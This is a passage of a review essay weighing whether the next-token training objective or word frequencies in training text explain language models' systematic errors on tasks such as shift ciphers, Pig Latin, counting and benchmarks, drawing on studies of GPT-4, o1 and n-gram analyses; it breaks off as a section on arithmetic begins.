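# Whether training data statistics or the next-token objective drive language model behaviour off-distribution

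## What next-token training rewards, and what lies outside it

A language model is a neural network that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A program uses those probabilities to write, picking one piece after another. Developers train these networks mainly to predict existing text, but people also use them for other tasks, such as picking a random number, estimating the chance of rain or decoding a cipher. The networks' mistakes on these tasks follow regular patterns. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the training goal, the training text or something else. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because of the training goal itself.

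The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Users can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values shift weight towards the likeliest token, and at 0 the program always takes that token. For example, two tokens at 60% and 40% become 69% and 31% at a temperature of 0.5. The frequency of a word in a model's output therefore depends partly on the temperature, which is set outside the network.

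*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes the stages of training in order. The first and longest is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text, the corpus. This produces a base model. All later training is called post-training and produces a tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, which keeps the prediction objective but changes the data to helpful responses to instructions. Training on human preferences then changes the objective itself. A second network, fitted to people's judgments, scores the responses, and the optimiser raises the score. Maximising the score alone would favour putting all the probability on the single best-scoring response, so developers add a penalty for drifting far from the earlier distribution. Many developers now also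 add reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

### The loss and its minimiser

At each position in the training text, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when q is 1 and about 4.6 (using natural logarithms) when q is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

Consider a corpus with very many sentences of the form "I flipped a coin and it came up …", of which 60% end in heads and 40% in tails. (The figures are invented.) If the model gives heads the probability q, its average loss on the last word is

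−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

At q = 0.5 this comes to 0.693, and at q = 0.9 to 0.984. The minimum, 0.673, lies at exactly q = 0.6. The same holds for any context x and any set of next tokens y. Write p for the distribution in the text and q for the model's. The expected loss then splits in two:

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, the entropy of the text, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's predictions match the conditional distribution of the training text.

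With unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent any distribution, and an optimiser that reaches the minimum, a model trained on text in which 60% of coin flips are heads will output heads 60% of the time. This could be explained by the objective, which rewards matching the text, or by the frequency of heads in the text. No observation of the model's behaviour on prompts from the corpus can decide between these explanations, because they give the same prediction for every such prompt. Even changing the objective may not change the outputs. For example, the squared error of the predicted probabilities has the same minimiser as the usual next-token loss.

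### Three readings of an output probability

A user who asks a chatbot for a fair coin flip wants heads half the time. A perfect text predictor gives heads 60% of the time, because that is how often heads appears in the text it predicts, and this is correct by its training objective. Wagner and Abend argue that much confusion in the field comes from conflating three things an output probability might represent.

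A model's probability for a coin-flip outcome may stand for how often that outcome appears in text, here 60%, or how often it happens in the world, which is close to 50% for real coins. The two agree only if the writers saw the outcomes and reported all of them faithfully, which they seldom do. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which models leaned towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas leave out the colour.

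On the remaining reading, the model should give the best answer. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone calling unseen flips is right 60% of the time by always calling heads, but only 52% of the time by calling heads on a random 60% of flips and tails on the rest. A responder judged on accuracy should therefore put all its probability on heads. With a fair coin, every way of calling is right half the time, so accuracy alone gives a model no reason to produce the even split the user wanted rather than always answer heads.

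The wording of a prompt can change how a model interprets the task. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should resemble its frequency in text. If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, "are" should get a probability near 1, provided it is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend conclude that several published gaps between the two kinds of measurement are not defects in the models. A model can also state a probability in words. Asked about the coin, it might reply "50%" but still produce heads in 60% of its flips (measured models tend to favour heads), because the stated figure and the sampled frequency are different outputs.

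Their argument is conceptual. It describes what an ideal predictor or responder would do, and only experiments can show whether trained networks come near either ideal. But it does imply that a narrow spread of answers is not in itself evidence that post-training caused it. In ordinary text, the text after a question is often somebody's single best answer, so a base model that imitates such text will concentrate its probability on one reply even without preference training.

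### What counts as off-distribution

The strictest definition comes from probability theory and counts a prompt as out of distribution when it has zero or vanishing probability under the training distribution. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, use a graded version that measures how far the test distribution diverges from the training distribution. Both definitions are precise but hard to apply, because nobody can write down the distribution behind a web-scale corpus. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, acknowledge that even the definition is not obvious for complex real-world data, so they work with small artificial languages.

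A looser definition suits the tasks in dispute. A task is off-distribution if its prompts differ markedly from the training text, or if its success criterion differs markedly from predicting such text. "Flip a coin" is an ordinary prompt, and a corpus will contain many replies to it, but the task is off-distribution because success means an even split between heads and tails over repeated requests rather than a likely continuation. Decoding a message in an unfamiliar cipher can be off-distribution in both ways.

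Many standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, may be more similar to the training data than they seem. Researchers often treat a good score as evidence of generalisation because the questions are supposedly new to the model. Chung and Kim trained models of 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters on subsets of 8.5 to 60 billion tokens from four corpora, and tested them on ten benchmarks without giving worked examples. They measured how well the word frequencies of each corpus predict those of each benchmark, ignoring word order. For their largest models, a closer match went with a higher score on all eight benchmarks they plotted.

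The ranking of corpora changed with the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, a mid-sized model scored 65.9 when trained on the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu and 54.6 when trained on the older web corpus C4. FineWeb-Edu was also closer to the test in vocabulary use. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the plausible continuation of an everyday scene, C4 was the closer match and the model trained on it scored slightly higher, 41.3 to 40.2. Chung and Kim infer that many benchmarks are "only weakly out-of-distribution".

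That inference needs some caution because the corpora differ in style and subject as well as word counts, only three or four were compared, and some scores are close to chance. The mid-sized models got 23% to 26% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would get about 25%. As one might expect, the pattern also failed on some tasks. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the corpus with the best word match produced by far the lowest score, 61 against about 80 for the others. Word overlap also did not explain results on mathematical problems or in other languages.

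Training and test data can also overlap by posing the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training items that reword a test problem or pose a more general problem with the same solution. The search covered all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems from CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

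To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues further trained models on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over stories. When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 items, the estimated natural rate, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Heavier training on duplicates did not improve Olmo 3's score on a related detective-story test, but that test is a weak control because the model was already near chance on it. Training on passages that only resembled the questions had almost no effect. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not explain the gain, although further training and pretraining are different settings. Whatever the explanation, a high benchmark score is weak evidence about how a model behaves off-distribution.

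### Where the loss leaves behaviour open

Real training falls short of the ideal limit, so the objective and the data can begin to have separate effects. Data are finite, so rare words and rare combinations get poor estimates. When Chung and Kim raised the training set from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the word frequencies stayed practically the same, but the smallest model's score on ARC Easy rose from 57.0 to 62.4. Capacity is also limited, and a network that cannot fit everything must make some errors. The loss weights each context by its frequency. If a kind of prompt makes up one context in a billion, even a divergence of 5 on those prompts adds only five billionths to the average loss, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to correct it.

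*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that networks with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks. Longer training still improved results on those tasks after the loss had levelled off, and larger networks did better than smaller ones at equal loss. The paper attributes this to an implicit bias of the training algorithm, meaning that standard training tends to reach solutions that transfer better than others with the same loss.

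For prompts that never occur in the corpus, one can prove that the training loss does not determine how a model continues. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy language of strings in which some number of a's precedes the same number of b's. Its two rules are that the counts match and that no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, and no continuation can fix that, but adding "bb" still satisfies the first. Because "abaa" has zero probability in the language, the loss is the same whatever a model does next, even with infinite data.

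In their experiment, Transformers (the network design behind most current language models) completed such prompts in line with the first rule 43.7% of the time on average. Individual runs ranged from 34% to 63%, even though the design, data and objective were the same. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more versions with an added loss on rule-breaking prompts. The version pushed towards unequal counts followed the first rule 0% of the time, and the one pushed towards equal counts followed it 83% of the time. On the language itself, the three versions had nearly the same loss: 0.0215 for the ordinary one, and 0.0223 and 0.0199 for the other two. The added versions are artificial, so they don't show what ordinary training produces, but they do establish that the loss does not distinguish between models that complete rule-breaking prompts very differently.

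A second result from Reizinger and colleagues covers prompts with a small but non-zero probability, which arguably includes almost every prompt under a web-scale corpus. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from an idealised distribution with this ability and swap the two most likely answers, but only on texts with the exact form of a worked-example prompt. Long prompts of that form are so rare in the distribution that the altered version can stay arbitrarily close to the original in divergence, yet it no longer gives the right answer. This is an existence proof in a stylised setting, but it implies that low loss alone cannot explain why trained networks learn in context.

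The network's own bias determines the behaviour that next-token training leaves open, and this bias depends partly on the network's design. Mészáros and colleagues trained several designs on strings that begin with b and contain an even number of a's, then gave them prompts that begin with a. An LSTM (an older recurrent design), a Mamba model (a newer alternative to the Transformer) and a Transformer had nearly identical test losses of 0.276, 0.274 and 0.277. On the new prompts, they kept the number of a's even in 86%, 59% and 45% of cases respectively, where chance is 50%. The Transformer's results varied greatly between runs. The three designs also ranked in the same order on ordinary prompts, so the difference is not purely an off-distribution effect. The Transformer did best on the more complex languages, so no one design is better in general. Architecture is therefore a possible cause,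 alongside task and data.

### The question and four accounts

Four accounts offer different explanations of why language models err systematically on off-distribution tasks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) summarises the prediction-objective account, which holds that training for next-token prediction makes models better at producing probable text than improbable text, even when the task has one right answer and probability should not matter. The frequency account attributes errors to how often particular words, numbers and tasks occur, alone or together, in the training text. The Bayesian account holds that models approximate rational inference from prior expectations and the evidence in the prompt, and that their errors reflect those priors and the inexactness of the approximation. The post-training account holds that instruction tuning, preference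 training and reinforcement learning cause the errors by reshaping the distribution the base model had learned.

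## The case that the prediction objective drives behaviour

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out the prediction-objective account at length. Autoregression is next-token prediction, and the embers are the traces it leaves on tasks unrelated to predicting text. McCoy and colleagues infer a system's likely strengths and faults from the problem it developed to solve, as biologists do with animals. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food. Adaptations to an old problem can also cause trouble in a new way of life. For example, biologists trace some human back pain to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

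McCoy and colleagues follow the psychologist John Anderson in dividing the problem into three parts. For a language model, the task is next-token prediction, the data are Internet text, and the architecture is a neural network, normally a Transformer. They treat all three as joint causes. They leave out post-training because they conjecture that pretraining, which lasts much longer, does more to shape a model.

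They make three predictions, which they apply even to tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. Models should do better on tasks with many examples in the training text than on equally complex tasks with few. They should also do better when the correct answer is probable text than when it is improbable. The probability of the input should matter too, but less. Each prediction is that one thing is harder than another for a language model, not that the model cannot do the harder thing, so a better prompt or a larger model that raises every score would not refute them.

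The probability of the input matters less than that of the output because it affects the result only through how much training the model has had on a particular string. The encoded form of "time" probably appears more often in training data than that of "emit", so a model may convert "time" more reliably. This should matter only where success depends on experience with the particular string. The probability of the output matters in the same way, but it can also determine which answer a model gives when the model spreads probability over several. Networks nearly always do this to some extent, because they rarely assign a probability of exactly zero.

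### The argument from Bayes' rule

Write x for the input and y for a candidate output. The model's problem is to find the y with the highest P(y|x), and Bayes' rule rewrites that quantity as

P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x).

The likelihood, P(x|y), is how probable the input would be if y were the answer. The prior, P(y), is how probable y is as text, regardless of the input. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so the most probable answer is the one with the largest product of likelihood and prior.

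In a deterministic task, the prior should not affect the answer. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. If the shift is known, only one message could have produced a given ciphertext. That message has a likelihood of 1 and every other message has a likelihood of 0, and zero times any prior is still zero. But a trained network only estimates the likelihood, and its estimate will usually give wrong messages a likelihood slightly above 0, so their priors affect the answer.

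An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a ciphertext stands for a rare word, and the network estimates a likelihood of 0.9 for that word and 0.05 for a similar-looking common word. The common word occurs 100 times as often, so the prior weights are 1 and 100. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior weight gives 0.9 for the correct word and 5 for the wrong one, which normalise to about 15% and 85%. The likelihoods favour the correct word by 18 to 1, but the network outputs the wrong word about 85% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0.

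If the common word is correct, the same likelihoods give products of 90 and 0.05, and the network is right more than 99.9% of the time. So the same imperfect decoder can look almost flawless on common answers and poor on rare ones. Better decoding shrinks the gap, but in this example the likelihood wrongly assigned to the common word has to fall below 0.009 before the rare word has the larger product.

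McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a network is trained to solve, and they expect a system that solves it well to behave roughly as if it multiplied a likelihood by a prior. They do not claim that the network actually performs this calculation. Its errors will lean towards common text only if its mistakes about the likelihood do not happen to cancel the prior. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this, because it is an identity that holds for any conditional distribution, so the argument has to assume it. That seems a reasonable guess about trained networks, but it needs testing.

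### The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested two tuned OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a temperature of 0, mostly with plain prompts that described the task and asked for the answer. The eleven tasks were decoding shift ciphers, translating to and from Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, swapping articles with the words before them, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplying, applying a linear function, encoding with a keyboard cipher and recalling birthdays. Because the models process text as tokens rather than letters, McCoy and colleagues also tested whether they could spell 1,000 single-token words. Both models scored above 99%, so an inability to spell does not explain the failures.

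To vary output probability, they made three sets of sentences. The high-probability set was 100 sentences from an online news service. For the medium set, they used a language model to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. For the low set, they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, leaving the first and last in place. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" To vary task frequency, they paired a common version of a task with a rare one, such as forming an acronym from the first letters of words and forming one from the second letters.

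| GPT-4's task | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | probable v. improbable answer | 51% v. 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | probable v. improbable answer | 97% v. 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | probable v. improbable answer | 83% v. 28% |
| Forming acronyms | probable v. improbable answer | 76% v. 67% |
| Translating English into Pig Latin | common v. rare variant | 42% v. 23% |
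| Forming acronyms | first v. second letters | 76% v. 3% |
| Sorting words | alphabetical v. reverse order | 80% v. 32% |

Shuffled sentences are unusual in ways besides their low probability, so probability alone may not explain the largest gaps. In the acronym test, every answer was a real seven-letter word of two tokens, and the gap was only nine points, though still statistically significant. Counting is an even cleaner test, because neighbouring numbers should be about equally hard to count to. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters with 97% accuracy and lists of 29 with 17%, presumably because people write "30" more often.

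The models' wrong answers are better evidence than their scores. In one test, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word of a natural sentence with an unlikely word at most two letter edits away, then encoded the result. In one sentence, a bridge "of their own" became a bridge "of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own". Both models produced the more likely word more often than the correct one. On a shift of 10, which GPT-4 had barely learned, some of its answers were almost unrelated to the ciphertext, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy and a version of the sentence about the quick brown fox. The derivation predicts this, because the prior dominates when the likelihood is weak.

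A word's unconditional frequency does not explain some errors. With a cipher shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", which is the rarer word. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which were about ciphers and so made "decryption" more probable.

Shift ciphers gave the most striking results for task frequency. In the web corpus C4, the most common shifts are 13 (used in online forums to hide spoilers), 3 (Julius Caesar's choice) and 1 (the simplest illustration). GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on each of the three common shifts and below 3% on each of the other 22. GPT-4 did worse on 13 than on 1 or 3, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI's training text differs from C4.

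The Pig Latin variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the variants' frequency in text, from 23% for the rarest to 42% for the most common. The sorting test used numbers as a control. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending.

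As the account predicts, input probability had a weaker and less consistent effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, it got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones. The effect was not significant for reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms, and its direction varied for counting. The exception was birthdays, where accuracy ranged from 99% for the most-mentioned public figures to 23% for the least-mentioned. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model can only have learned each one from text.

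Shifting letters by 13 places also allows a direct comparison of input with output, because the alphabet has 26 letters, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 scored 51% when the ordinary English was the output and 21% when it was the input. Reversing a list is also its own inverse, and the corresponding scores were 97% and 86%.

### When the model writes out its steps

Asking for an answer straight away may exaggerate these effects. A chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, lets it apply the rule letter by letter. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested this on shift ciphers with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. They sorted seven-letter strings of exactly two tokens into five levels of probability, from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such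 as "xcbrouw", and encoded each string with all 25 shifts.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. With a chain of thought it averaged 32%, and accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. The other two models showed similar trends.

Accuracy also fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. A decoder would behave like this if it counted along the alphabet in small hidden steps, each with some chance of error, and could count in either direction (going back 25 places is the same as going forward one). A shift of 13 takes the most steps and so should be the hardest, yet accuracy jumped there. That jump is better evidence that task frequency affects accuracy than the high scores on shifts of 1 and 3, which are easy as well as common. In a regression on GPT-4's answers, output probability, the frequency of the shift and the number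 of steps each had a significant effect.

Prabhakar and colleagues then compared the letters in GPT-4's chains with its final answers. To produce a final answer, GPT-4 only had to join letters it had already written. With a shift of 4 and improbable answers, it got every letter right in 21 of 100 cases, but gave a wrong final answer in 14 of those 21. It might, for example, write S, T, A, Z and conclude STAY. When the answers were probable, it got the final answer wrong after only 7 of 26 correct chains. The same tendency also corrected some mistakes, since GPT-4 reached the right answer from 34 of 74 faulty chains when the answer was probable, but from only 1 of 79 when it was improbable. Ignorance of the cipher can't easily explain the wrong answers that followed correct chains. The bias towards probable text was strong enough to override letters in the model's own output.

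*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives one example from a later model, GPT-4o, which was asked to undo an alphabet shift of 3 on two nonsense words. GPT-4o described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is correct, but the first should have been "rakibo". GPT-4o instead produced a real English word with a similar beginning.

GPT-4 could do the shifting, since it was nearly perfect when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers and kept the same structure. The number version removed two difficulties, because numbers don't form familiar words and the model doesn't need to know each letter's position in the alphabet. Listing those positions in the prompt helped with the letter version, but the jump in accuracy at a shift of 13 remained.

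When GPT-4 was told to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about the level of the plain prompt. The chain of thought therefore helped because it put the letters in the text that the model conditioned on, and there was little sign that the model calculated silently.

### After reasoning training

All of these models had been through post-training, but none had been optimised mainly for working through problems. OpenAI optimised o1 for this, using reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems with a long chain of thought that users cannot see. If the prediction objective causes sensitivity to probability, a system trained heavily on another objective might lose that sensitivity. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the original set of tests on o1's September 2024 preview version.

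Output probability still affected o1's performance on all four tasks used to test for the effect: ciphers, Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal. On ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's with a plain prompt, but they still differ by 45 points.

Task frequency had a much smaller effect. On the original items, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks tested. It may no longer have been sensitive to frequency, or the items may have been too easy to show a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted substantially better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On ciphers, it did equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answers were probable, but better with 13, the more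 common shift, when they were less probable.

OpenAI withholds the text of o1's hidden chain of thought but reports its length in tokens, which gives another measure of difficulty. On all four output-probability tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. Task frequency had a less consistent effect on length. For acronyms, o1's accuracy was 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but the second-letter version took far more tokens. The rarer cipher also took more tokens, while the other three pairs of tasks showed almost no difference.

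McCoy and colleagues regard these results as consistent with their approach. Reasoning training should make a model good at rule-governed tasks, while the next-token training that o1 presumably also had should still have its usual effects. They suggest that these effects could persist because the process of generating text still favours probable strings, or because a model that considers several chains of thought selects those that end in a plausible-looking answer. This reading is sensible, but they did not predict how much reasoning training would reduce the effects. The o1 result gives their account only modest support because either a large or a small reduction would have been consistent with it.

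The evidence from later reasoning models is more indirect. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that, on shift ciphers, automatically generated instructions raised accuracy more for uncommon shifts than for common ones. The instructions also helped weaker reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its low setting. One possible reason is that they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, models do worse on rare tasks partly because they lack a ready method, which a prompt can supply. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many errors on names in two of its ciphers. This fits the output effect, since names are often improbable strings, but names also differ from ordinary words in other ways.

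The 45-point gap was measured on an early reasoning model, so it shouldn't be assumed to hold for the systems of 2026. Stronger models may get all of the original items right, in which case accuracy could no longer reveal an effect even if one remained. The o1 results suggest that a fair test would need harder items or a count of the tokens used on each.

### How much of this belongs to the objective

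The experiments establish that these models were sensitive to probability, but it is less clear that the results support the prediction objective over its rivals. Task frequency is a property of the training text, and the argument for its effect is that neural networks do better on tasks with more training examples. The same would be true of a network trained to classify photographs, so a supporter of the frequency account could use all the task results as evidence.

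Any system that uses a prior to decode noisy input would show the output effect, although the effect looks more specific. A spelling corrector that weighs word counts against likely typing errors will also turn a rare word into a similarly spelled common one. People make this kind of correction too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi in which readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took the daughter to be the one receiving the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people decoding the sentence about the owl would make the same correction as GPT-4. They also expect people to be better at ignoring probability in tasks such as Pig Latin, but they did not test any people.

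The original argument contains a reply to the general objection. All neural networks are statistical systems of some kind, but the task and the training text together "dictate which statistics they are sensitive to". For language models, these are the statistics of word sequences. A network trained only to decode ciphers, on messages that contain every word equally often, would make mistakes, but it would have no reason to prefer "own" to "owl". Next-token training rewards a network for matching the frequencies of text, so it builds in the prior that later distorts the decoding. However, the hypothetical cipher network also has different training data. The reply makes the objective part of the explanation, along with the training text, but doesn't separate their contributions.

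One recent result suggests that the objective leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which shift cipher had produced them. Random letters favour no shift over any other, so a consistent preference has to come from the model. All three models had clear preferences, but their patterns differed. All three were pretrained on next-token prediction, so that objective cannot explain the differences. They might come from the data, the architecture or the post-training, which the experiment does not separate. The preferences it measures also may not carry over to decoding accuracy.

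Some behaviour seems more closely tied to producing text in order. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the price of a pen, given that a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and the pen costs $2 less. When told to answer first and then explain, it said $1.25. Its explanation correctly calculated that the pencil cost $2.25, but then repeated the wrong price for the pen. When told to explain first, it correctly said 25 cents. A model that writes from left to right cannot go back and change its answer, and it bases each new word partly on the words it has already written. The asterisk experiment is consistent with this explanation. But both results concern how a program generates text from a model, and a network trained with a different loss would face the same constraint if it also wrote one token at a time.

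A deeper limitation is that all these studies varied the prompts, not the training. McCoy and colleagues, and later Prabhakar and colleagues, compared easy and hard items within finished models. They did not compare models trained on the same data with different objectives, or with the same objective on data with different frequencies. Because OpenAI has not published its training text, they had to estimate frequencies from public corpora. Every model they tested had also undergone post-training, which may have strengthened or weakened the effects. Isolating the objective would require training models with other objectives on the same text and testing whether they still prefer "own" to "owl".

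## The case that frequencies in the training text drive behaviour

Every model in the dispute was trained to predict the next token, so the objective alone cannot explain why a given model does better on one number or name than on another. Under the frequency account, these differences come from the training corpus. In the strongest form of the account, a model's outputs track how often a word occurs, how often it follows the words before it, and how often the terms of a question appear near the answer. Anyone with the corpus and a good search tool could then predict many of the model's errors without examining the network.

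### Counting a corpus

Testing this claim requires counts from a model's training text or similar text. Most developers keep their training text private, but some large corpora are public. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes four of them, with about 5 trillion tokens in total: Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

The index uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the sorted list is a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca. The four entries that begin with "a" are adjacent, so a program can count the a's by finding the first and last of them. The same method counts a phrase of any length in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens, in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

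An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from counts alone:

P(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context).

Suppose "the tired dog" occurs 40 times in a corpus and "slept" comes next in 30 of them. The model then gives "slept" a probability of 75%. A longer context usually gives a better prediction, but most long contexts never occur in the corpus. The usual remedy, called backoff, is to drop the earliest words until the remaining words occur in the corpus. If "my neighbour's tired dog" never occurs, the model uses the counts for "tired dog".

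Older n-gram models rarely used sequences longer than five tokens. Liu and colleagues instead predicted the next token from the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus. On human-written documents held out from the Pile, their method was correct 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model.

Neural models do not simply reproduce such a table. Where Llama 2 gave the actual next token a very low probability, the count-based method still got more than 20% of the tokens right, so the network had not learned some regularities that a search would find. However, when the models generated text by always choosing the most likely token, the output matched longer stretches of the corpus than human writing did. Liu and colleagues suspect that this method leads to excessive memorisation.

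### How well counts describe ordinary predictions

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how often simple counts lead to the same next token as a Transformer. Nguyen used rules that look at up to seven tokens and can keep each one, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. For example, the rule "the * dog" combines the counts for "the tired dog", "the brown dog" and every other phrase that fits the pattern. It might predict "barked" even if "slept" is the most common word after "the tired dog". For each of the Transformer's predictions, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the Transformer's.

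The main test used a 160-million-parameter network trained on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-4. On unseen stories, the best rule's top choice matched the network's 78% of the time. The network's top choice was the actual next token about 70% of the time, so the rules must also have matched some of its errors. Nguyen found the same pattern with a 1.4-billion-parameter network trained on Wikipedia, where the rules agreed with the network on 68% of tokens and the network was right on 55%.

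These figures depend on hindsight, because Nguyen chose each rule from several hundred after seeing the network's prediction. A single rule fixed in advance, ordinary backoff over seven tokens, agreed with the TinyStories network only 57% of the time. With enough rules, some will inevitably match the network's top choice, so comparing whole distributions is a better test. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, with 0 for identical distributions and 1 for no overlap. Nguyen found an average distance of 0.27 for the best rule and 0.47 for backoff, so the rules do capture part of the network's behaviour, although 0.27 is still a sizeable gap. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because the method does not predict which rule will fit.

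Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, reduced this freedom by fitting one formula to all the words that a given network scored. The formula is a weighted sum of the logarithm of the word's overall frequency, the logarithm of its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They calculated similarity from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar ways close together. They applied the formula to 1,418 snapshots of networks at different stages of training, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The test words came from web sentences absent from the training corpora.

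At its peak, the formula explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the networks' log-probabilities, depending on the network. The peak came early in training, when the networks had learned which words are common but little about context. A network that ignored context and gave every word its overall frequency would score 100%. With further training the fit fell, most of all for the largest networks, which by then were also doing better on standard benchmarks, so counts explain considerably less about the most capable networks. After the first few dozen steps (slightly longer for the two smallest networks), the fit never fell below 50%.

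The percentage measures how closely a model's probabilities for words in ordinary English sentences follow the formula, not how many answers the model gets right on a task. A system that understood those sentences perfectly would also score well to some extent, because words that make sense in a sentence tend to have high 5-gram probabilities and to resemble their context in meaning. A more specific finding is that networks gave common words more probability than their 5-gram counts justified, and still did so late in training. This kind of bias could turn "owl" into "own" in a cipher.

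The pattern also held across architectures. Michaelov and colleagues trained a Transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model, which is a modern recurrent design, on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 steps, the log-probabilities of any two networks correlated at 0.93 or higher. The Mamba and RWKV networks were small, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Agreement on ordinary sentences also doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere, as the toy-language experiments of Mészáros and colleagues showed.

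The formula fit about equally well whether the counts came from a network's own corpus or from another one. It therefore seems to capture English web text in general, and its fit can't show that a particular corpus shaped a particular network. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the next-token task may be the main cause of the phases they observed. If so, a close fit to counts on ordinary text supports both the frequency account and the prediction-objective account.

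### Arithmetic

Frequency effects are more informative on tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. The product of two numbers, for example, does not depend on how often people write them. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, ran an early test on three open models trained on the Pile, the largest being the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then asked the models to add and multiply. The first number in each question was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50.

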